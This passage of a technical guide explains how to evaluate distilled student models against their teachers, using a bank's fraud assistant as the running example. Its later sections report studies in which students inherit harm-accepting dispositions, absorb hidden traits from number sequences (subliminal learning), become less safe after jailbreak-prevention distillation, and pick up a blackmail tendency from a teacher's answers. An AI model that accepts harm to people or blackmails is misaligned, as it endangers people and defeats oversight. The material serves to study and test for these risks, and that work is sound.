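If students often match their teachers poorly, their improvement may have another source. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models to investigate this. Their main control, random control distillation, keeps the training procedure but replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every answer, so the target isn't random despite the name. This target contains no information about the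 case and only discourages the student from becoming too confident, a technique known as label smoothing.

The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs, with one teacher for each task. The weight on the teacher's or the uniform target was the best of three. The student had the same design as the teacher except on ImageNet, where it was smaller.

| Task | Labels only | Distilled from the teacher | Uniform target |
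|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Photographs, 200 classes, randomly altered in training | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

On the first three tasks, a training target that contained no information about the individual case worked better than the teacher's probabilities. A developer who compared distillation only with ordinary training would have credited the teacher with gains that were possible without one. On ImageNet and Shakespeare, the teacher's probabilities did help.

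Mason-Williams and colleagues then measured agreement separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers. Where students clearly copied the teacher, agreement rose more on the wrong answers. On the Shakespeare data, the largest increases were about 10 percentage points on wrong answers and just over 2 on right ones. The researchers call this pattern negative asymmetric transfer and consider it a safety concern.

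The finding is easy to overstate because these are changes in rates. An accurate control already agrees with the teacher on most of the cases that the teacher gets right, so agreement on those cases can rise only a little. If the same increases applied to the bank's teacher, the student would share about 6 more of the teacher's 60 errors and 19 more of its 940 right answers. Some of the newly shared errors would replace different errors that the student would otherwise have made, so they would not reduce its accuracy.

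*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distils models that identify which kind of particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. Distillation brought the student closer to the teacher in all 30 pairs, more than halving the KL divergence on average, and removed many more mistakes than it added. The exception was a group of cases in which the teacher was least confident and wrong about half the time. In those cases, a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation made the student more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes. The bank should expect the same risk with borderline fraud reports.

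### When fidelity and accuracy rise together

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, reached a more favourable conclusion by giving the student less data than the teacher. These are their results on CIFAR-100:

| Student's data as a share of the teacher's | Accuracy with labels only | Gain from label smoothing (points) | Gain from distillation (points) |
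|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Label smoothing gave about the same small gain throughout, so it can't explain the large gains from distillation on little data. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that a student's gain in accuracy correlated strongly with its gain in agreement with the teacher. They propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion to say that most of the benefit goes with closeness to the teacher, although a perfect match is neither necessary nor achieved.

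Much of the conflict arises because the teachers' probabilities differed in how much information they added to the labels. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had learned from images that the student never saw, and its probabilities passed on some of that knowledge. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave teacher and student the same images, and their teachers had often memorised them. One teacher classified 99.98% of its training photographs correctly. On a memorised image, the teacher's probabilities are almost identical to the hard label, so the student learns little more from them than it would from the label.

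Mason-Williams and colleagues' results support this explanation. When the teacher had memorised the training photographs, distillation lowered the student's disagreement with the teacher only from 15.3% to 15.1%. When they altered the photographs at random during training, the teacher's accuracy on them fell to 84%, and distillation lowered disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. The uniform target still gave the most accurate student, so copying the teacher more closely did not make distillation the better choice.

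The studies also disagree about students that see all the teacher's data. For these students, distillation clearly beat label smoothing in the last row of Lanzillotta and colleagues' table. Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned the temperature for each dataset, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, which leaves less information in the lower-ranked answers. The datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't resolve the disagreement.

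The correlation is weaker evidence for copying than it appears, because higher accuracy alone can increase agreement with the teacher. With 10% of the data, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8%. If the teacher is about 74% accurate, that improvement raises the minimum possible agreement from about 10% to 35%. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared each student with one trained on labels, which doesn't remove this effect. A control student distilled from an independent teacher would have helped to remove it. Their comparison with label smoothing is better evidence that the teacher's information matters.

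### Accuracy and reasoning in language models

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that language-model students that agreed more with their teachers were not generally more accurate. The study covered students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, several teachers and three distillation methods. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest models by up to 10%, but that of the largest by only about 1.3%.

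They measured the relation between agreement and accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was weak on commonsense questions. It was negative on all six sets of mathematics problems, and significantly so on two (−0.63 and −0.37).

This result comes from a different kind of comparison than that of Lanzillotta and colleagues, which may be why the two seem to conflict. They compared students of one design, varying the training signal or the amount of data. Ramesh and colleagues pooled students of different sizes with teachers of different quality, and the larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation. A capable student that disagrees with a weak teacher can be right more often than a small student that copies it. The negative correlations therefore don't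 show that a given student would improve by copying its teacher less.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured "reasoning fidelity", the overlap between the wording of the student's and the teacher's solutions. Its correlation with accuracy was between −0.25 and 0.01 on the mathematics problems, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. They warn that students may reach right answers without preserving the teacher's structured reasoning. The warning is reasonable, but the measure doesn't check the steps. A student can follow the same steps in different words, or copy most of the wording and change the one step that matters. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking and doesn't check the steps either. If the bank needs an explanation to be sound, its staff have to read it.

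High agreement on text has its own trap, since a student and teacher can agree on almost every token of a wrong answer.

### Agreement on unfamiliar cases

Agreement measured on one kind of message may not carry over to another. Khan and Tiwari's distilled classifier changed 9% of the original's decisions on familiar kinds of question but 45% on questions from public benchmarks. The original was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, so many of its choices there were probably easy to change. Still, testing only on familiar questions would not have revealed such a large difference.

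A student can match its teacher's outputs while relying on different features of the input, and then diverge from the teacher when conditions change. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues built images in which a photograph, a picture of clothing below it and the position of a patch of random pixels each predicted the right label. Students trained by standard distillation mostly learned the simplest feature available, the patch. When the teacher and student were trained on data containing different features, they could learn to rely on entirely different ones.

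If the bank's student checks only for the word "fraud", it would still agree with a more careful teacher on every report that contains the word. The bank should therefore also measure agreement on reports without the word, and on recent messages that were not used in training.

### Churn and flips

Churn is the opposite of agreement, and the bank could also limit it during training. Flips count only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in a study of language models compressed mainly by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%.

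Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a right answer can become wrong in several ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the model's first and second choices. The gap is usually wider when the model is right, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become right, which offsets the losses.

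Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, the most extreme of eight cases compared two 4-bit versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

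These studies concern quantisation and pruning, so their percentages don't predict the churn of a distilled student. A student usually has different parameters throughout, so it has more ways to differ from its teacher. Newly correct answers can still offset newly wrong ones, as with the bank's two models, which flip between 24 and 120 answers with no change in accuracy.

Churn also affects how many cases the bank needs. Singh gives a formula for showing that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin $m$, when their true accuracies are equal and a share $d$ of cases flips:

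$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of correctly doing so. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the bank needs 371 messages if 2.4% of answers flip and 1,855 if 12% do. Its 1,000 messages are enough only in the first case. Passing the test would show only that average accuracy is similar, which was already true of the bank's models.

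Some decisions change between runs of the same model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that restarting a 4-bit model changed up to 20 decisions in one case and 22 in another, while quantisation changed 139 and 136. Before attributing a difference to distillation, the bank should run the teacher twice on the same messages and count how often its decisions change.

### When to aim for fidelity

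Fidelity is most useful when the teacher has learned something that the student could not learn from the available labels. This is likely for the bank, which has few labelled fraud reports and whose teacher was trained on far more text than the student will be. The bank may also want the student to inherit well-calibrated probabilities, and Stanton and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a closer copy to have them.

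Stability can also be worth some sacrifice. The fraud team may have built its routines around the teacher's decisions, and customers may complain if identical messages get different treatment after an update. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) shows mathematically that distilling from the old model gives approximately the same result as training under a limit on churn. Distillation is therefore a natural choice when a company wants a replacement that changes as little as possible, provided the old decisions were good.

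Correctness matters more than matching the teacher wherever the bank knows the right answer and the teacher often gets it wrong. The bank also has little reason to aim for a close match when the teacher is no more accurate than a student trained on labels, or when the teacher is unsure about borderline messages.

The bank can use disagreement to decide which messages its staff should read. A message that both models answer the same way can't affect which of them is more accurate. To compare accuracy, staff need to judge only the messages on which the models differ, between 24 and 120 of the 1,000 in the example, and sort them by which model was right and how serious the error is. They should also read a sample of the messages on which the models agree, because shared mistakes never appear among the differences. Tests of particular behaviours can cover cases that are rare in ordinary messages.

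An agreement target would be a poor substitute for this reading. Two students might each differ from the teacher on 24 messages, giving both 97.6% agreement. If one loses twelve fraud reports and corrects twelve routine errors, while the other corrects 24 routine errors and loses nothing, the bank should want only the second.

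## Test for behaviour the student has lost or picked up

The bank learns little from counting disagreements on everyday messages about situations that rarely come up in them. A student may have lost a behaviour that matters only in such situations, or picked up one that nobody wanted. Losses are easier to look for because the bank can check whether the student still does what the teacher does.

### Four comparisons on the same input

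Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, built a set of tests called MetaCompress. The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models for program code, and three distillation methods produced the students. One method shrank CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. The models decided whether two pieces of code were equivalent (clone detection) and whether a piece of code had a security flaw (vulnerability prediction). Most students came within about 3 percentage points of their teacher's accuracy.

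MetaCompress gives teacher and student the same input and checks four relations between their outputs. The table shows how often the students broke the first three and how large the average gap was on the fourth.

| Relation | What must hold | Clone detection | Vulnerability prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | The models' first choices match | 3% to 7% | 29% to 36% |
| Similar probabilities | The KL divergence from teacher to student is at most 0.5 | 3% to 13% | Up to 31% |
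| Preserved confidence | Where the teacher is at least 90% sure, the student gives the same answer and is at least 90% sure | 3% to 4% | 43% to 62% (GraphCodeBERT only) |
| Aligned calibration | Among cases with similar teacher confidence, both models are about equally accurate | 0.2 to 6.3 points | 1.6 to 14.3 points |

The student with the 62% figure was 59.3% accurate, against 60.8% for its teacher. Although their accuracy differed by only 1.5 points, the student failed to reproduce most of the teacher's confident answers. But a teacher that is right only 61% of the time on a yes-or-no question may be overconfident, and the relation doesn't check whether its confident answers were right. On clone detection, where the teachers were about 97% accurate, the students reproduced nearly all of their confident answers.

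The second and fourth relations are weaker tests than they seem. If the teacher gives fraud a 90% chance and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is only 0.37, so the pair passes the second relation. The bank should use a limit based on its own cut-off. The fourth relation doesn't use the student's confidence, so a student whose confidence was always 100% could pass. It also needs the right answers, which the other three don't.

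Metamorphic testing usually means changing an input in a known way and checking how the output responds, as in CheckList's invariance tests. Awal and colleagues use the term for MetaCompress, which does not change the inputs, and some later summaries get this wrong. Wang, for example, describes MetaCompress as a test under behaviour-preserving transformations and attributes to it a 285% figure from a separate experiment.

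That experiment did change the inputs. Attack software renamed the variables in a program, without changing what the program does, and looked for names that made the model change a correct answer. The students' performance dropped by up to 285% more than the teachers'. The large gaps occurred only with CodeBERT on clone detection, and under some attacks a student was more robust than its teacher. One of the worst-hit students had also lost the most accuracy before any attack, scoring 93.1% against the teacher's 96.7%. It was already making twice as many errors as the teacher, so there was some warning in the ordinary score.

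The bank can run both kinds of test. Rewording messages takes more work than comparing outputs on the original messages, but it can show that a student relies on particular words.

### Classes and groups of people

Concern that shrinking a model causes uneven losses began with methods other than distillation. Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, can preserve overall accuracy while changing how well the model handles particular classes. In 2020 they found that pruning and quantisation consistently worsened the unequal treatment of under-represented groups.

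Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, asked whether distillation does the same. They divided a model's accuracy on each class by its overall accuracy, so that an equal proportional drop in every class would not count as a change, and compared five training runs of each model. In one pair of models tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the teacher was 81.0% accurate and a student trained only on labels was 78.7% accurate.

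| Distillation temperature | Student's accuracy | Classes that differ from the teacher | Classes that differ from the student trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.8% | 397 | 83 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 206 | 215 |
| 10 | 80.0% | 78 | 426 |

Raising the temperature from 2 to 10 increased accuracy by little more than a point, but the number of classes on which the student differed from its teacher fell by four fifths. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see little reason to choose one temperature over the other.

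People are most likely to quote this study's finding that distillation significantly affects up to 41% of classes. That figure compares a distilled student with one trained on labels, so it doesn't measure what a student has lost relative to its teacher. It also counts improvements. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so it would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if nothing had changed. The 78 classes in the last row are not far above that.

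For groups of people, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used a dataset of social media posts that a model must classify as toxic or not. They compared two rates across the groups that the posts were about, the share of toxic posts caught and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. The larger difference, in percentage points, is the fairness gap in this table:

| | Accuracy | Gap by gender | Gap by race |
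|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Student trained on labels | 73.3% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Distilled at temperature 1 | 73.6% | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Distilled at temperature 9 | 73.7% | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The two distilled students are almost equally accurate, but one's gender gap is less than a third of the other's. That student also has a smaller gender gap than the teacher, but its racial gap is nearly three times the teacher's, so a good score on one fairness measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. A gap can also shrink because a model got worse for the group it used to serve best, so the bank should look at each group's rates. The improvement didn't continue at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly uniform and carry little information.

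This evidence is more favourable to distillation than the history of pruning would suggest. The bank still has to check its own groups, but its test set is too small for that. If its 50 fraud reports came equally from speakers of five languages, each group would have ten, and one missed report would change that group's miss rate by ten percentage points.

### Refusals

A student can also become less safe while learning from safe examples. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on a safer teacher's answers to about 28,000 unsafe requests in ten languages. They then counted unsafe answers to a different set of requests. The teacher answered 3.1% of these unsafely.

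| Student | School mathematics, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after | Unsafe answers after training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.6% → 53.0% | 5.0% → 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% → 87.5% | 5.7% → 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.4% → 62.6% | 12.5% → 13.9% | 5.9% |

The rise for Llama was not statistically significant. Mathematics scores fell by 5 to 8 points in all three students, so nobody could have told from those scores that one student's unsafe answers had quadrupled.

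Zhang and colleagues partly blame about a third of the teacher's answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. The last column shows the results without these answers. Two students became safer than they were at the start, but the mathematics scores did not recover. Removing a random third of the answers instead would help to show whether the type of answer mattered or only the amount of training.

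All three students had received safety training before the experiment, and they lost some of their own caution, which narrow new training can overwrite. The bank should therefore compare a student with the model it started from as well as with the teacher. Language also matters, because in Swahili and Javanese, which the training data lacked, the Qwen student gave fewer unusable answers after the experiment's training but more unsafe ones.

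Students don't always inherit the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests, from their teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students learned the intended caution without the excessive refusals. A teacher's refusal rate, whether high or low, is a poor guide to its student's.

### A disposition carried by correct answers

Students also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the sequences of actions that AI coding agents take, such as searching, editing and running tests. The sequences of a distilled agent and its teacher were about half as far apart as those of other pairs of models. Such habits may be harmless, but success rates don't reveal them.

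In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied the inheritance of a more serious behaviour, accepting a risk of harm to people. They prepared two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, that scored about the same on exams but differed in how readily they accepted such a risk. They tested both on scenarios in which a model managing an operation must either pursue its goal or avoid a stated risk to someone. One version avoided the harm in 56.3% of scenarios and the other in 24.9%.

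Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, and the resulting training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Each student learned from one version's answers:

| Student | Exam score: cautious teacher | Exam score: harm-accepting teacher | Avoids harm: cautious teacher | Avoids harm: harm-accepting teacher |
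|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The Qwen students differ by 27.7 points in how often they avoid harm, which is almost nine tenths of the difference between their teachers. Their exam scores are within 2 points of each other, and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not reliably distinguish them either. A bank that checked only accuracy and refusals could have approved any of them.

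The 27.7-point gap overstates the risk to a typical buyer, because Tang and Yen had deliberately pushed the two teachers in opposite directions. A Qwen student of the unaltered teacher avoided harm in 45.6% of scenarios. Using the harm-accepting teacher instead lowered that rate by 14.6 points, which is still a large change to pick up along with correct science answers.

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for tokens that one teacher would have chosen at that point in the text and the other would not. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Ignoring them in training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen students and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite students. Ignoring the same number of random tokens did not reduce it consistently.

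This remedy has two weaknesses. It requires a second version of the teacher for comparison, which most buyers don't have. Also, most of the narrowing in the Qwen students came from the cautious teacher's student becoming less cautious, while the harm-accepting teacher's student only went from 31.0% to 31.7%.

Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference, and it could add a new one. The Qwen student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training when Ministral-8B rewrote the unaltered teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more often when Granite rewrote them.

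The two teachers' students also still differed after training on people's preferences between safer and less safe answers. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student rose from 31.0% to 39.3%, while the unaltered teacher's rose to 52.1%. The Granite students scored 65.5% and 72.5%, respectively, after this training. Fine-tuning on written safety examples made all four students much worse, leaving them below 8%.

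Students trained by on-policy distillation with the two teachers still differed by 7 to 9 points. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, based on a Mistral model, and there the difference was small for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason.

### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up a trait from training text unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

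Students also picked up harmful traits in this way. A student trained on numbers generated by a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. A student trained on the same teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain this. Its core is easy to see for a squared-error loss. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's extra training moves its parameters by a small amount $\delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the parameters alter the outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, and one small step of imitation moves the student by a multiple of $J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between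 the two movements is

$$\delta^{\top}\big(J^{\top}J\,\delta\big) = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the inputs, the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and it almost always moves partly along it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for other reasons as well. The theorem covers only one small training step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will acquire.

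Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. A Ministral student picked up almost nothing, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Reading the data would not have revealed the bias, because a classifier trained to tell one biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance (AUC 0.53).

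Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended heavily on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. A student trained with one system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original 8.9%.

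The title is probably too strong, since Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier that used no such add-on. But the finding about prompts matters for testing, because a test under the wrong system prompt can miss a trait completely. The bank should therefore test with both the prompt its product will use and the one used in training.

Newer work weakens the rule about shared starting points without overturning it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences passed between models with different starting parameters, training data and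 designs. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), by contrast, letter-counting skill passed between models with the same base, but a student from another family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Choosing a student from a different family than the teacher therefore lowers the risk from meaningless data. It offers less protection with ordinary text, as the Granite students of a Qwen teacher show.

### Why deleting bad examples may not work

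Deleting the answers that show a teacher's unwanted trait often does little to keep the trait out of the student. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal Google DeepMind report of June 2026, examines why. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, means training on written answers.) The report covers three traits of a Gemini model: doubting that the year is 2026, expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that it is wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

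Researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another project, Olmo, and varied the source of the answers. With answers from a larger Gemini model, the student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With answers from Olmo's own training data, it did both much less. These two traits therefore came largely from the teacher's answers. Negative emotion depended little on the teacher and fell when the prompts changed.

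Next, the researchers picked out the prompts most closely related to each trait, 734 involving dates and 540 involving role-play. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect. Keeping them but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the trait, even though Gemini had written all the other answers.

One explanation is that milder signs of the trait remain elsewhere in the data, and the student generalises from them when nothing contradicts them. Another is that the student infers what kind of assistant would have written all the answers and fills in that assistant's other traits. The experiments don't show which is right. Google DeepMind counts them as evidence that subliminal learning isn't the cause, because the teacher and student had different starting points. That argument is weaker now that others have found some transfer between such models.

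Suppose the bank's teacher model tends to tell worried customers that an unfamiliar payment is probably nothing. Deleting those replies from the training data could still leave the student with the same tendency. It would be better to keep the customers' messages and have staff or a different model write good replies to them. A different model may introduce traits of its own, so the bank has to test it too.

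### A trait that did not transfer

A student model does not inherit all of its teacher's behaviour. In July 2026 CTGT, a vendor of AI models for finance, published *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The paper reports a test of whether a student that learned financial reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash had also learned to censor topics that are sensitive in China.

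The design separates censorship from general reluctance by pairing each sensitive question with one about a similar event elsewhere. For example, a question about the famine of the Great Leap Forward is paired with one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the sensitive questions than on their counterparts. The difference was 0.4 points for the American model that CTGT started from and −1.4 for the student after distillation.

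This result shows that a buyer shouldn't assume a student shares every fault of its teacher, and that a fairly small set of paired questions can check for a specific fault. The bank could pair questions about its own fees with questions about a competitor's to see whether the student protects the bank. CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes the distilled models on the same page, although it has released its questions and data. The training covered only financial reasoning, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the same teacher taught a student to answer general questions. It also doesn't contradict Tang and Yen, who used different models and measured a general disposition instead of the avoidance of particular topics.

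### A test order for limited time

A team with a few days can't test everything, so it makes sense to start with failures that are serious and easy to detect, and to leave open-ended searches until last.

1. Test the required actions, using the product's real system prompt and tools. For the bank, this means fraud reports and ordinary messages that should stay out of the queue, plus any confidence figures that staff will rely on. If the student breaks a limit, fix that first, because the fix may change every later result.
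2. Give both models a few thousand recent messages. Read the ones where the teacher is at least 90% sure of fraud and the student is not, and then a sample of the reverse.
3. Break down the errors by type of message, language and customer group. Where a group has too few cases to judge, collect more before drawing a conclusion.
4. Test refusals with unsafe requests and with harmless ones that resemble them, in every language that customers use. Run the student's starting model on the same requests to see whether distillation removed caution that it already had.
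5. Reword messages that the student handled correctly, and add incomplete or ambiguous ones. Wang recommends such cases for assistants in high-risk fields, where the model should know when to hand over to a person.
6. Find out which models wrote or rewrote the training answers. Test the teacher for traits that would matter in the product, such as favouring the bank or accepting harm to reach a target, and use paired questions where possible. If the teacher shows a trait, give the same questions to the student and its starting model.
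7. Spend the remaining time on long conversations in which the student's goal conflicts with the customer's interest, since accuracy and refusal tests rarely create that conflict. If something odd appears, train a control student on another teacher's answers to the same prompts to find out whether this teacher is the source.

The last two steps matter most for a student that can act on its own or give advice. The clerk's mail sorter can only choose a folder, so testing it could reasonably stop after the third step.

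## Decide whether the student may replace the teacher, and report what was lost

Unlike the mail sorter, the bank's assistant needs all seven steps. These steps produce a long list of results, some better than the teacher's and some worse. The bank must use them to decide whether the student can replace the teacher, and tell the people who rely on the assistant what has changed.

### From test results to a decision

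1. Before testing, fix the exact version of the student, the test cases and the limits.
2. Compare each required behaviour with its limit, using a confidence interval. If the whole interval meets the limit, the student passes. If the whole interval breaks it, the student fails. Otherwise the bank needs more cases and keeps the teacher in the meantime.
3. List the remaining differences between student and teacher, and classify each one.
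4. Accept, restrict, repair or reject the student.

For the third step, the bank can use Wang's four categories:

| Kind of difference | Example for the bank | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss | The student misses fraud reports buried in long messages | Restrict, repair or reject |
| Acceptable narrowing | The student can no longer write poems | Record it |
| Intended correction | The student forwards plain reports that the teacher missed | Keep it |
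| Unmeasured difference | The bank has only eight test messages in Polish | Leave Polish to the teacher until staff have tested more |

One round of distillation can improve a student's answers while making its reasoning worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter medical student model from 81.8% to 84.2%, but the share of faulty steps in its written reasoning rose from 22.8% to 30.6%, as graded by another model. That loss may be acceptable if users see only the answer, but it is harmful if doctors rely on the reasoning.

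The bank can accept a student that meets every limit and has no harmful losses. It can restrict a student that fails only on cases software can recognise in advance, such as long messages. If the failures have a known cause, the bank can repair or retrain the student. If neither works, it should reject the student.

Some teams automate this decision. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release check that counts any test nobody ran as a failure. The bank should copy that rule for its required behaviours, since otherwise a student could pass a test because someone skipped it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that holds a release for engineers to review if it narrowly misses a threshold, and rejects it at once if a score falls far below, for example under 70% of the threshold. That example would be too lenient for fraud reports. The bank requires 92%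 of them to reach a human, so a student would be rejected at once only if it passed on fewer than about 64%. The original student passed on 70%, so it would only go to review.

If the bank distils a student and then quantises it, the bank should test the model after each stage. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) recommends this because testing only the final version can't distinguish a stage that removed a behaviour from a later stage that failed to restore it.

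### How many cases a limit needs

The teacher passed on 47 of 50 fraud reports, or 94%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the teacher's interval runs from about 84% to 98%. The bank therefore hasn't shown that its current system meets a 90% standard, let alone its own 92%. The original student's 35 of 50 gives an interval of 56% to 81%, so it clearly fails. Benchmark scores can be just as imprecise. In *UniComp* (2026), a distilled model scored 25.3% on 198 difficult science questions, with an interval from 19.7% to 31.7%.

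A test with no failures is easier to interpret. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. If that chance is at most 5%, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $f$.

| Claim about the failure rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 8% | 36 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

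No test can prove that the student never misses a plain report, as the bank's rule requires. If the student catches all 299 plain reports in a test, the bank can claim a miss rate below 1%, and it should state that figure instead of "never".

These numbers assume independent cases. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows that intervals are too narrow when several cases share a source, such as one patient or one customer. If each source supplies $m$ cases and the results within a source have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ cases give about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With three reports from each of 100 customers and a correlation of 0.5, the bank's 300 reports give only as much information as 150 independent ones. Hong and colleagues correct the interval by treating each source as a unit. *The Frontier Must Grow* more simply counts each family of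 related tasks once.

Because a model's decisions can change between runs, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running each case three to five times and counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. A student that forwards a particular report 95% of the time would pass all five runs only 77% of the time.

### Not worse by more than a margin

A student can meet the bank's limits and still be worse than the teacher. Suppose the bank retrains its student and collects 500 new fraud reports, with these results:

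| Invented example | Reports | Teacher missed | Student missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reports | 300 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports without the word "fraud" | 120 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
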